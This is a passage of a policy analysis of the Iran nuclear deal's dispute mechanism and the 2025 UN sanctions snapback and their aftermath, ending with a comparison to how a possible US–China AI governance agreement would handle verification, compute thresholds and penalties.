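On 24 January, before the first 15 days ran out, Borrell (2020) announced as Coordinator, in *Statement by High Representative Josep Borrell following consultations with JCPOA participants*, that the members agreed they needed more time and that the timeline was "therefore extended". He gave no new deadline. Iran apparently agreed to the extension, although Asharq Al-Awsat reported that it had not formally recognised the process and that officials were therefore unsure when the 15 days had begun.

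Borrell soon said publicly that he would keep postponing the deadline. According to the Reuters report *Europe to Avoid Taking Iran Nuclear Dispute to U.N* (Emmott, 2020), he wanted to avoid a time limit that would push the dispute to the Security Council. No deadline could have forced the E3 to take the dispute there, because notifying the Council was optional. But once the 35 days had passed, they would have had to choose openly between acting and backing down.

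Iran filed a complaint against the E3 on 3 July. Crisis Group reported that Iran's spokesman cited the E3's draft resolution against Iran at the IAEA's board and their failure to keep their commitments. The British government replied that Iran must engage with the process the E3 had started, according to the UK government's *JCPoA implementation* (2020). Two weeks later, Borrell (2020), in *JCPOA*, extended the time for handling Iran's complaint, using almost the same words as in January and again setting no deadline.

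The commission now had two open complaints, and it discussed them together. Expert talks covered both Iran's nuclear activities and the effects of the American withdrawal. This made sense for negotiators, since any solution would have to deal with both, but it meant that neither complainant got an answer to its own complaint.

EEAS's *Dispute Resolution Mechanism (DRM)* shows that the complaints remained open for years. The commission met in February, September and December 2020, and the ministers met on 21 December. On 14 September 2023 the E3 wrote that Iran's non-compliance was still unresolved and that they would not lift the further sanctions the deal required them to lift that October. On 6 October Borrell reported that the participants still had "diverging views", and the EU kept the sanctions.

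Three years and nine months after they complained, the E3 had in effect used their first remedy by ceasing to perform some of their commitments. Iran counted this as another European breach.

The long extension later gave Iran a procedural defence. The E3's UN envoys, Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward (2025), sent the Security Council a notification, *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général*, that listed years of meetings as proof that the E3 had tried to resolve the dispute. It counted the ministers' meeting of December 2020 as a session of the Joint Commission, while the EEAS describes that meeting as the result of an agreement to hold an "informal" meeting. The notification did not mention an Advisory Board. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), Iran called the claim that the E3 had exhausted the mechanism in 2020 "simply false".

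The E3 had a reasonable answer. The board was optional, either side could have asked for it, and more than five years of talks had clearly failed. But the E3 could have avoided the argument by agreeing only to fixed extensions, perhaps of 60 days each. The complainant would then have had to decide at the end of each one whether the talks were still worthwhile, and everyone would have known when the procedure was over.

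The deal also did not require Iran to pause the disputed activities while the complaint was open. Curtis and Lincy expected in February 2020 that the E3 would tolerate delay if Iran took no further steps. They suggested that less cooperation with inspectors or more enrichment at Fordow might change the E3's position. Iran later did both, but the E3 did not notify the Council until August 2025.

By the E3's figures, Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew from 372.3 kg in November 2019 to 8,413.3 kg in May 2025, and its highest enrichment level rose from 4.5% to 60%. Members can agree to extend talks only if the accused state freezes its work, because otherwise it can keep building during the extension.

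### The Vienna talks

The delay did preserve the deal until a new American president took office. In December 2020 the remaining ministers welcomed the prospect of an American return, and in April 2021 the commission's members met in Vienna to negotiate that return.

The United States was no longer a member, so it negotiated with Iran indirectly. The Coordinator held meetings of the commission and talked separately with the Americans. One group of experts worked on which sanctions the United States would lift, and another on which nuclear steps Iran would reverse. As *Non-Compliance and Nuclear Disarmament* describes, the members held six rounds of talks by that June, and the United States lifted sanctions on three former Iranian officials and two companies as a sign of good faith.

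The talks resumed late in 2021. In early March 2022 Borrell announced a break "due to external factors" and said that a final text was essentially ready. On 8 August he said that everything negotiable had been negotiated and was in a final text, and that the remaining decisions were political ones for the governments to make. The governments did not reach an agreement.

They disagree about why the talks failed. The E3 say that Iran twice rejected workable texts, in March and August 2022. Araghchi blames American domestic politics and intransigence, and says the Europeans brought in unrelated issues. *Non-Compliance and Nuclear Disarmament* attributes the failure to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began shortly before the March break. The invasion may explain the timing of that break, but the parties did not accept another final text in August either.

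The same chapter credits the commission with resolving the crisis caused by the American withdrawal. That is too generous, since the United States did not return to the deal. But the talks show that a commission can be useful to a state that has left it. The remaining members already had a chair, regular meetings and technical experts, and the Americans could negotiate through them without first settling whether they had a right to a seat.

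### Did the mechanism buy time?

Mallard and Sabet suggest, in what they call an optimistic view, that the dispute mechanism may have given Iran and the Europeans a way to cool off before their dispute became a larger crisis. The E3 formally objected in January 2020 without ending the deal, and UN sanctions stayed lifted for another five years. That left time for the Vienna talks, which nearly succeeded and produced a final text.

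The mechanism was only partly responsible for the delay. The E3 could have obtained the same delay by not complaining at all, as they had done for most of 2019. By complaining, they gained a dated complaint that they could use later and put some pressure on Iran. Mallard and Sabet also find that each side used the mechanism mostly to signal dissatisfaction and did not pursue it very far. The delay also had a drawback, because Iran's enrichment programme advanced much further during it than it had before the E3 complained.

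The other reading is that the commission could not judge its most important participant, the United States, which controlled the sanctions that foreign banks feared and could alone undo most of the deal's economic value. The United States could block a finding against it while it was a member, and after it left, the others could express regret but could not penalize it. Iran's remedy instead affected the Europeans, who then complained about Iran.

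This second reading explains more of what happened, including the delay. The E3 hesitated to finish their complaint partly because the only penalty available would have punished Iran for a breakdown the United States had started, and would also have removed Iran's remaining reasons to stay in the deal. A faster procedure would not have solved that problem.

Independent judges might not have solved this problem either. The International Court of Justice ruled against the United States within three months on a few kinds of goods, and the United States responded by ending the treaty. For a ruling to work, the losing state must stand to lose a benefit it values if it does not comply.

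The remaining members had little they could withhold from the United States. Iran stayed within the limits for a year after the withdrawal, so the United States kept the nuclear restrictions it had bargained for while taking back the sanctions relief it had given in return. Its main loss within the deal was its vote, including its veto over sensitive exports. Another small group of states could give its members more to lose by leaving if it tied benefits such as access to technology or inspection data to membership, provided that the remaining members could cut off a state that left.

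## Restoring sanctions without a veto

The remaining members could do little to the United States, but they had a much stronger penalty for Iran. Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council passed six resolutions that sanctioned Iran and restricted its nuclear programme. Resolution 2231 ended them in January 2016, on terms that allowed a single dissatisfied state to bring them back.

### The reversed vote

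Under the Security Council's ordinary rules, Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions if Iran broke the deal. According to Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, interviewed for Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back*, concern about such a veto led the negotiators to devise snapback. Snapback avoids the veto by changing the question the Council votes on.

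In paragraphs 11 to 13 of Resolution 2231, the UN Security Council set out the following steps:

1. A state in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it believes is significant non-performance. The EU cannot do this, because the right belongs to a "participant State".
2. Any Council member can submit a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
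3. The Council votes on the draft within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the Council has not adopted such a resolution, all six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.
5. The complaining state can stop the process before then by telling the Council that the issue has been resolved.

| | Ordinary sanctions vote | Snapback vote |
|---|---|---|
| What the Council votes on | Whether to impose sanctions | Whether to keep them lifted |
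| Effect of one veto | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Effect of doing nothing | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

A single French, British or American veto would bring the sanctions back, even if the other fourteen members of the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Germany, which has no permanent seat, could start the process, but the sanctions would then return only if another state vetoed continued relief or fewer than nine members voted for it.

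Since the complaining state judged for itself whether a breach was significant, it did not have to prove its case to the Council.

### One penalty, with an expiry date

Snapback restored all six resolutions at once, whatever the size of the breach. The Council could decide otherwise only by passing another resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

The old resolutions were also stricter than the deal. They required Iran to suspend all uranium enrichment, banned work on heavy-water reactors and activity related to ballistic missiles, and restricted arms sales, finance and shipping. Restoring them would also close the procurement channel. Iran had said it would treat the return of the sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments, so restoring them would probably end the deal they were meant to protect.

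Companies had limited protection. The restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to existing contracts if they were consistent with the deal, Resolution 2231 and the earlier resolutions. On a plain reading, a company could not use this clause to finish work that the earlier resolutions had banned. Any firm considering a long contract in Iran had to allow for one government making it illegal with 30 days' notice.

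The power to restore sanctions would expire with the rest of Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. Since the process took 30 days, a state had to start it by mid-September. If nobody did, any later sanctions would need a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. But under paragraph 9, Resolution 2231 would not expire if the old sanctions had already returned, and those sanctions had no end date. In 2025 the E3 therefore had to choose between restoring sanctions indefinitely and losing the power to restore them, unless the Council agreed to extend the deadline.

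### The American attempt in 2020

The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Its immediate aim was to keep the UN arms embargo on Iran, which was due to end that October. On 14 August it asked the Security Council to extend the embargo, but only the Dominican Republic voted with it (Johnson, *Pompeo's Attempt to "Snapback" UN Security Council Sanctions on Iran*, 2020). Six days later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo delivered a snapback notification to the Council's president and announced that "virtually all" UN sanctions would return in 30 days (Iran Watch, *Secretary Michael R. Pompeo at a Press Availability*, 2020).

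Craft (2020), the US ambassador to the UN, set out the American legal argument in *Letter dated 21 August 2020*. Paragraph 10 of Resolution 2231 lists the United States by name among the "JCPOA participants", and paragraph 11 gives the right of notification to a "JCPOA participant State". Craft argued that the Council could have limited this right to states that were still taking part or still keeping their commitments, but had excluded only the EU, by adding the word "State". On this argument, nothing the United States announced in 2018 could have removed it from the list, because only the Council can amend its resolutions.

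Craft also answered the objection that a state cannot claim rights under an arrangement it has broken. She wrote that the deal was a set of non-binding political commitments, and that the United States had therefore broken no international obligation when it stopped carrying them out.

Most of the other governments concerned rejected the United States' claim that it could start snapback. The deal's remaining participants stated that it could not, according to a letter from Iran that the United Nations (2020) circulated. China called the American notification "nothing but a political show". The Arms Control Association pointed out that President Trump had said in 2018 that the United States was no longer a participant, and that his national security adviser, John Bolton, had dismissed snapback as an option for the same reason. Iran's ambassador called the move an abuse of process, according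 to the USIP, an American institute for conflict research.

The text supported the United States more than this reception suggests, because the list names it without setting any condition. But the list appears in a sentence encouraging the participants to settle their disputes through the deal's procedures, which the United States had abandoned. In paragraph 13, the Council also expected Iran and the other participants to try to resolve the complaint during the 30 days. Both passages make more sense if "participant" means a state that is still taking part in the deal.

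According to Davenport, the Council's president said the United States could not use snapback because it was no longer a participant. The UN kept running the procurement channel, which a valid snapback would have closed. The drafters could have avoided the dispute by writing "a state that is participating at the time of the notification".

The snapback rules also left open who would decide whether a notification was valid. Snapback needed no majority, but the Council's president and the UN's staff had to accept that it had begun. The E3 seem to have understood this by 2025. Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, noted that by acting in August the E3 would finish the process before Russia was to take over the presidency in October.

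### The E3's case against Iran

In a letter of 8 August 2025, the E3 offered to extend the snapback deadline by six months if Iran let IAEA inspectors back into its nuclear sites, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They said that Iran did not take up the offer, and on 28 August they notified the Council.

The notification, which Beutin and colleagues sent on behalf of the three foreign ministers, relied mainly on an IAEA report of 31 May. Iran had enriched 408.6 kg of its 8,413.3 kg stock to as much as 60%, when the deal allowed it 300 kg at 3.67%. The E3 wrote that the 408.6 kg was more than nine "significant quantities", the IAEA's term for enough material that someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The notification gave other examples:

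- Iran was enriching uranium at Fordow, where the deal banned it, and had begun using advanced centrifuges there to reach 60%.
- It had exceeded the limits on heavy water and on testing advanced centrifuges.
- It had stopped the IAEA's monitoring under the deal, and the agency no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had made.

These breaches were much larger than the two small heavy-water excesses that the United States could point to in 2018. A stock of 60% uranium for which the E3 could see no credible civilian use is "significant non-performance" on any reasonable reading. Iran's representative still told the Council in September that Iran had not breached the deal. This was more a legal claim than a factual one, since Iran regarded reducing its commitments as a permitted remedy.

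The figures were also out of date, because the IAEA had compiled them before the bombing of June 2025. The E3 said they had played no part in planning or carrying out the attacks.

### Thirty days in September

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 August | The E3 notify the Council |
| 8 September | South Korea, as the Council's president, introduces a draft to keep the sanctions lifted |
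| 9 September | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on how to resume cooperation |
| 19 September | The draft fails, with 4 votes for, 9 against and 2 abstentions |
| 26 September | A Russian and Chinese draft for a six-month extension fails by the same count |
| 27 September, 8 p.m. in New York | The sanctions return |

Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for the first draft, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft was five votes short, so it would have failed even if France, Britain and the United States, which voted against it, had no veto power.

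The outcome still depended on the Council voting on whether to continue sanctions relief rather than whether to impose sanctions. Nine members opposed relief, exactly the number of votes needed to pass an ordinary resolution, but Russia and China could have vetoed any new sanctions those nine proposed.

The E3 and Iran kept negotiating during the 30 days. Under the Cairo agreement, Iran would reportedly submit a report on its highly enriched uranium and then negotiate a new inspection system with the IAEA. Security Council Report wrote that this did not seem to satisfy the E3, because Iran had accepted no deadlines and nobody could check what it did before the sanctions were due to return. France's representative said Iran had taken no concrete steps on inspections or the missing uranium and had offered only "intermediate options" on talks with the United States.

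Russia argued that Iran had made serious progress on all the E3's conditions. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 until 18 April 2026. An early version of their draft would have stopped the Council from considering the deal's implementation during those six months, which would have prevented the E3 from using snapback. Russia and China removed that passage, but the draft still required nothing from Iran in return.

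Both sides were therefore willing to wait six months but disagreed about what Iran should do first. The E3 had reason to be wary of another open-ended delay, given how far Iran's programme had advanced during the last one. But Iran had only weeks to act on a new inspection agreement, three months after an attack on its nuclear sites. Davenport thought it unrealistic to restore full compliance in 30 days and favoured a limited deal like the one the E3 had proposed. If the Council's 2015 resolution had allowed short extensions of the deadline, the two sides could have gained time without a new one.

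### Did the E3 have the right?

Iran, Russia and China maintain that the sanctions never returned. They argue that the E3 had broken the deal and so could not use the procedure. In July 2025 Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, wrote to the Council that the E3 had lost their status as participants through "flagrant violations". Iran accused them of failing to deliver the promised economic benefits, siding with the United States and keeping sanctions they were due to lift in 2023.

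The three governments also argue that the E3 never exhausted the dispute mechanism. In a letter published by the IAEA, Araghchi wrote that Iran, Russia and China had explicitly rejected the E3's 2020 complaint. The three governments' UN envoys repeated both arguments in *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025), on the day Resolution 2231 was due to expire.

The British representative replied that a participant's notification of what it believes is significant non-performance "is all that is required". The E3 said they had kept their own commitments and had tried for more than five years to resolve the dispute, both within and outside the deal's procedures.

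The E3 have the better case under the resolution. Paragraph 11 contains no requirement to finish the dispute mechanism, and in paragraph 10 the Council only "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures. The duty to try those procedures first comes from the deal itself, which was a political agreement. The procedural objection is therefore stronger as a complaint about how the E3 treated the deal than as a reason not to apply a binding Council decision.

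The argument about the E3's own conduct is harder to dismiss, because in 2020 the E3 had agreed that the United States no longer had a participant's rights. In 2025 they also took a position close to Craft's, that a notification was enough. But the United States had announced that it was leaving and had stopped attending, whereas the E3 had stayed. Russia and China kept meeting the E3 in the commission's working group on exports until at least May 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the E3 were no longer participants. If a state lost its right to complain after any breach, each side in a long dispute could disqualify the other.

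No court or arbitrator had the power to settle the question. The UN Secretariat acted as if the sanctions had returned, restoring the list of sanctioned people and companies and the website of the committee that oversees it. Russia's representative called its leadership's position "erroneous and unlawful", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

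The disagreement about 18 October depends on whether the E3's August notification was valid. If it was, the sanctions returned in September and paragraph 9 of Resolution 2231 stopped the resolution from ending them. If it was not, the resolution expired on schedule and the Council has finished considering Iran's nuclear programme. Most Council members take the first view. Russia and China take the second, and as permanent members they can obstruct much of what the Council does about Iran.

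### Sanctions without monitors

The negotiators in 2015 removed the veto from only one decision, whether the sanctions would return, and kept the ordinary rules for the decisions needed to make the sanctions work.

| Decision | What it needed | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the sanctions | No resolution to continue relief | Restored, though Russia and China deny it |
| Hold a meeting about them | Nine votes, with no veto | The Council met |
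| Choose a chair for the sanctions committee | Agreement in the Council | No chair reported by June; chairs of Council committees still unsettled in August |
| Approve experts to monitor them | Consensus | None approved |
| Extend the experts' mandate | Nine votes and no veto | Russia and China vetoed it |

The sanctions committee dates from 2006, and its mandate has no time limit, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. The panel of experts that is supposed to investigate violations for the committee had only a one-year mandate.

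Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how the committee became deadlocked. As Council president in March 2026, the United States took on the duties of the committee's vacant chair. It drafted a report on the committee's activities, but the committee approves its reports by consensus, and Russia and China objected. In April, the two countries apparently also blocked a US request to update the sanctions list and rejected the experts proposed by UN staff.

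The dispute spread beyond Iran. By August the Council had not agreed on who would lead its committees in 2026, a record deadlock (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*).

The Security Council voted 11 to 2 on Iran three times in 2026, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining each time. The votes in March and June were on whether to hold a meeting. Permanent members cannot veto procedural questions, so the meetings went ahead. On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed a proposal to extend the experts' mandate for a year.

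The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners, the Associated Press reported. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the resolution had no legal basis because the sanctions had never validly returned. Both explanations can be true, since Russia's position follows from its reading of Resolution 2231 but Russia also has an interest in preventing an investigation. According to VOA, the US government's broadcaster, the United States accuses Russia of acquiring short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and of sending Iran attack helicopters in January 2026, in breach of the restored resolutions. An independent panel could have examined those allegations.

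Western governments have looked for another way to monitor the sanctions. In June, Liberia proposed that UN staff report on them temporarily. The Associated Press mentioned a possible monitoring team that would include the E3 and the United States. It would follow the example of the team that governments set up to monitor sanctions on North Korea after a Russian veto ended the UN panel in 2024. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reported that on 1 October the United States was pressing for a new multilateral body. A team set up by governments themselves could collect evidence without Russian or Chinese consent, but Russia and China could dismiss its reports more easily than the UN's.

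The negotiators could have prevented part of this problem by having the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions return automatically with them. They could have let the UN Secretary-General appoint the experts without the Council's approval and kept the panel in place as long as the sanctions lasted. A state that rejected the sanctions could still have ignored the panel but could not have stopped it from reporting.

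### Governments that do not comply

Even a working panel could only have reported violations. UN sanctions depend on governments to stop shipments, freeze accounts and prosecute their own companies. Before the sanctions returned, Davenport warned that the Council has little leverage over states that do not carry out its decisions, and that Russia and China might ignore the restored sanctions. In June 2026 eight Western and Gulf states called on all UN members to apply the sanctions in full, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026).

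American sanctions had already ended nearly all the trade with Iran that the deal permitted, so the states that did comply had little left to cut. Davenport expected the UN measures to have little further economic effect. They mattered more for weapons, because the restored arms embargo made transfers such as Iran's supply of drones to Russia illegal again. However, only governments that accepted the embargo had a reason to stop such transfers.

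The sanctions also failed to bring inspectors back. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran said it would suspend cooperation with the IAEA after the sanctions returned, though the details were unclear. The E3 had made inspections one of their conditions for an extension, so restoring the sanctions removed one of Iran's reasons to allow them.

### Enforcement by force

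The bombing of June 2025 had already made the E3's penalty harder to enforce. Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors after the attacks, and some governments could regard sanctions as unjust so soon after Iran was bombed during negotiations. Davenport thought this might lead more countries to ignore the sanctions.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, five months after the sanctions returned. Iran struck neighbouring countries and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route out of the Gulf. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April, but the United States kept up a blockade of Iranian ports. Unlike UN sanctions, a blockade can stop ships without the cooperation of the governments that sent them. But the Joint Commission and the Security Council had no control over when the American blockade would end.

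The return of UN sanctions did not prevent the war, but there is little evidence that it caused the war. The first attacks came before the sanctions returned. Davenport had warned that snapback could lead Iran and the United States back toward conflict. The later war is consistent with that warning, but it does not show which of their many disputes was decisive.

By September the war had reached a stalemate. On the day Russia and China cast their vetoes, the United States imposed its own sanctions, which did not need the Council's permission, on two companies and three people it accused of helping Iran move money through digital currencies.

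The restored UN sanctions could still be useful in a negotiation. In June 2026 Britain, France, Germany and Italy said they were ready to lift sanctions on Iran (Xinhua, *Britain, France, Germany and Italy ready to lift Iran sanctions*, 2026). Lifting the UN sanctions would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. Russia and China would have to vote on ending sanctions that they say do not exist. They dealt with a similar problem in September 2025, when Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted while insisting that its vote did not recognise the E3's notification as valid.

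## How an AI agreement would differ from the Iran deal

The Iran deal's rules suited a case in which one state accepted limits, inspectors already knew how to measure them, and the Security Council had sanctions it could bring back. A drafter borrowing these rules for AI should first check which of those conditions would still hold. The most likely members of an AI agreement are the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries and resumed official talks on AI risks in September 2026. The table compares the Iran deal with an agreement between these two states and perhaps a few others.

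| Condition | Iran deal | AI agreement | Damage to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts limits | Iran | Every member | Serious for approvals and penalties, slight for meetings |
| Who checks them | The IAEA | No existing agency | Serious at first, but members could repair it |
| What the limits measure | Uranium and centrifuges | Chips and compute | Moderate for the limits, serious for remedies |
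| What returns after a breach | Six earlier UN resolutions | Nothing comparable | Serious |
| Whether the accused has a veto in the Security Council | No | Yes, for the two main members | Fatal to a UN penalty |

### Limits on every member

Iran was the only participant in the nuclear deal that had to limit its nuclear programme. In an AI agreement, the United States and China would each refuse limits that did not also bind the other, so each would have to inspect the other and be inspected itself.

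A veto inside the commission would have a different effect under an AI agreement. The other participants in the Iran deal could refuse an Iranian project with little consequence for themselves, because none of them needed Iran's permission to run its own reactors. If two rivals needed each other's approval for large data centres, either could hold up the other's projects, and the other could retaliate. An AI commission would probably have to rely more on notification and less on advance approval.

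A state that is behind in AI may also think equal limits favour the leader. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it, according to research summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). A cap on AI at today's level could meet the same objection. The Iran deal's negotiators had less of this problem because they were openly restricting one country and offering it sanctions relief in return.

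A defender of the model can reply that mutual limits would fix one of the deal's faults, which was that Iran's main remedy against the United States also hurt the Europeans. The injured state could suspend its own limits, and the state that broke the agreement would lose something it bargained for.

There is also a precedent for a commission between two rivals. START I, a treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, had a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), diplomats, military officials and technical experts from both countries met several times a year, and either side could call a special session. Much like the Iran deal's Joint Commission, they met in confidence and decided by consensus, and they helped resolve disputes under the treaty.

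Its successor under New START, the last treaty in the series, did less well. In January 2023 the United States reported that Russia had not attended a session of the commission since October 2021. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine. Neither government could outvote or fine the other, so the commission depended on both wanting the treaty. Suspending one's own limits as a penalty is also dangerous, because it restarts the competition the agreement was supposed to restrain.

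### No inspectors to call on

When the Iran deal began, the IAEA was almost 60 years old and already had inspectors in Iran. AI has no equivalent agency. The UN has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither inspects data centres. The panel published its first report in 2026, and all 193 member states could attend the Dialogue in Geneva that summer, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

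The IAEA reported how much uranium Iran had, so the Joint Commission mostly argued about what the limits meant. Without an inspectorate, an AI commission would have to argue about the facts too.

An AI agreement would be difficult to set up for technical reasons. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and that AI has no obvious equivalent. Inspectors at the Kalaye Electric Company found such particles after Iran had spent months cleaning up. If a government moved its AI chips out of a building, inspectors who arrived later might find nothing. Even if they found the chips, they would have to work out what the chips had computed, preferably without seeing a company's code or data.

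The best reply is that two states can inspect each other without an agency. Under several treaties, Washington and Moscow declared the number, type and location of the weapons covered, then checked each other's declarations with satellites and visits by their own inspectors. Baker thinks governments could check large stocks of AI chips in a similar way. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting big data centres would cost about as much as the nuclear inspections states already accept, or less.

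This argument depends on engineers first developing secure and affordable ways of checking how chips are used without exposing private data. Baker also recommends starting with a limited system, because the strongest nuclear inspections all grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they agreed to inspections of long-range ones.

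National inspectors have a further disadvantage when an agreement has more than two members, because their evidence comes from a rival government and the other members may have no independent way to confirm it. An inspection agency does not guarantee access either, since both Iran and Russia eventually kept inspectors out. Still, without an inspectorate, an AI agreement would start with weaker checks than the Iran deal had, and its members should probably accept only limits that those checks can verify.

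### Limits that lose their meaning

The Iran deal allowed Iran 300 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67%, an amount that would have been as useful to a bomb-maker in the deal's last year as in its first. An AI agreement would probably set a compute threshold, a number of calculations above which a training run needs permission or a safety check. As algorithms improve, developers can train an equally capable model with fewer calculations, so they could train increasingly capable models while staying below a fixed threshold.

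Suppose the threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and developers halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a model that once required 10<sup>26</sup> calculations would take only an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and its developer would not have to report it. Baker therefore suggests updating the threshold so that it continues to cover high-risk development.

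The Iran deal had a milder form of this problem, because newer centrifuges enrich uranium faster than old ones. Its negotiators limited both the number and types of centrifuge, and the commission adopted a method for comparing the capacity of different types. An AI commission could likewise convert different chips into a common unit. Counting chips is easier than judging software, although the same number of chips can do more as algorithms improve.

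The Joint Commission's rulings mostly relaxed Iran's limits, and they passed because every member wanted the deal to start on time. An AI commission would have a harder job because it would regularly have to tighten its threshold. Under a consensus rule, any member that benefited from an outdated threshold could block the change. The agreement could avoid this by including a schedule of reductions, but the members would have to guess the rate of AI progress in advance.

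A breach of an AI agreement would be harder to remedy than a breach of the Iran deal. Iran could dilute excess uranium or send it abroad, and inspectors could confirm that it had done so. A state can copy a trained model as a computer file, and nobody could be sure it had deleted every copy. Hatz notes that researchers who compare chips with uranium recognise that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel. A complaints procedure that begins after a forbidden training run may be too late, even if it finishes in the Iran deal's 35 days. An AI agreement would therefore have to rely more on checks before and during training.

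### No old sanctions to restore

Snapback restored earlier Security Council resolutions, so the Council did not have to negotiate new penalties after a breach. The Council has never passed AI sanctions, so the members of an AI agreement would have to write new penalties that they might one day face themselves.

The members of an AI agreement could still copy the timing of the Iran deal's penalties by agreeing on a list when they signed, suspending it at once, and letting it take effect after a complaint. It may even be easier to agree on penalties before anyone knows who will break the rules. But a list that nobody had ever applied would be less convincing than the Iran sanctions, which companies and customs officers had dealt with for years before the deal and could expect governments to enforce again.

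The closest equivalent to the old sanctions on Iran is the American restrictions on selling AI chips to China. In principle, the United States could relax them in return for Chinese limits and restore them after a breach. But when it proposed an AI incident alert system in September 2026, it kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The two governments still disagreed about the controls in November, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. By then, new American curbs were testing the wider truce between the two countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

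These restrictions could also penalize only one side, since the United States could restore them if China breached the agreement. Penalties in an agreement among equals must be reciprocal, so China would need something of similar value to withhold from the United States. Otherwise, the penalty would be as one-sided as the Iran deal's.

### Members with a veto

Iran had no vote in the Security Council. The United States and China are both permanent members, and each can veto its resolutions.

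In principle, snapback could work even against a state with a veto. If the United States complained about China, it could bring the penalties into force by vetoing continued relief, and China could not use its own veto to stop them. But China could do the same to the United States. Under the Iran deal, the complaining state alone judged whether a breach was serious, so the same rule in an AI agreement would let each government's main rival sanction it at any time. Neither government is likely to let the Security Council adopt a resolution with that rule.

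If they did, the accused could still obstruct enforcement, as Russia and China did by blocking the experts on the Iran sanctions. Other governments would also have to be willing to sanction one of the world's two largest economies. The Iran deal's history is discouraging on this point, because the other permanent members did not penalize the United States for leaving.

This is the most damaging of the five differences, and anyone defending the model has to give up the UN penalty to answer it. The START treaties had no such penalty, yet their commissions settled disputes for years. An AI commission could likewise interpret the limits and exchange information, with the loss of benefits as the only penalty. If the agreement also included states without a veto, such as Japan or the Netherlands, a UN penalty could be used against them, but they would have good reason to refuse a rule that the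 two largest members could escape.

### What AI researchers have taken from the deal

Writers on AI governance often compare AI with nuclear technology, but they have paid little attention to the Iran deal. Baker discusses it in an appendix on agreements with North Korea and Iran, and calls the procurement channel the deal's "one novel monitoring mechanism". Most of the deal's other measures were ordinary IAEA inspections, to be carried out more often or at more kinds of site. Baker also notes that such agreements usually restrict one state in return for economic or security benefits. All three agreements in the appendix were abandoned, though two, including the Iran deal, probably slowed a nuclear programme for some years.

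Baker's point is useful for drafting an AI agreement because AI chips are imported goods that a government might want to track, although being new did not make the procurement channel effective.

Wasil and colleagues studied five arrangements for controlling dual-use technology, among them the IAEA, the START treaties and the Chemical Weapons Convention. They treat the Iran deal as an episode of non-compliance in the IAEA's history. Their account ends in 2024, when there were still efforts to bring the United States back into the deal, so it omits the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites and the return of UN sanctions. Their general lessons are that an AI agreement will need strong verification, rules that can adapt to new technology, and benefits that give states a reason to join.

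Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including both of these. They most often cite the Baruch Plan, the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. Hatz's discussion of them does not include the Iran deal. Critics of the comparison object that AI is software, that private companies develop it, that it changes quickly, and that governments do not agree on how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that even a dissimilar precedent can be useful, because it helps to know which nuclear policies would fail for AI and why.

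That is a fair defence of studying the Iran deal, but very little work on AI agreements does so. Baker and Wasil et al. give the deal only a few paragraphs in total, and do not examine how the Joint Commission voted, ruled on exemptions or handled complaints. Anyone who wants to adapt those procedures has to start from the deal's own documents and history.

### Where the US-Chinese talks stand

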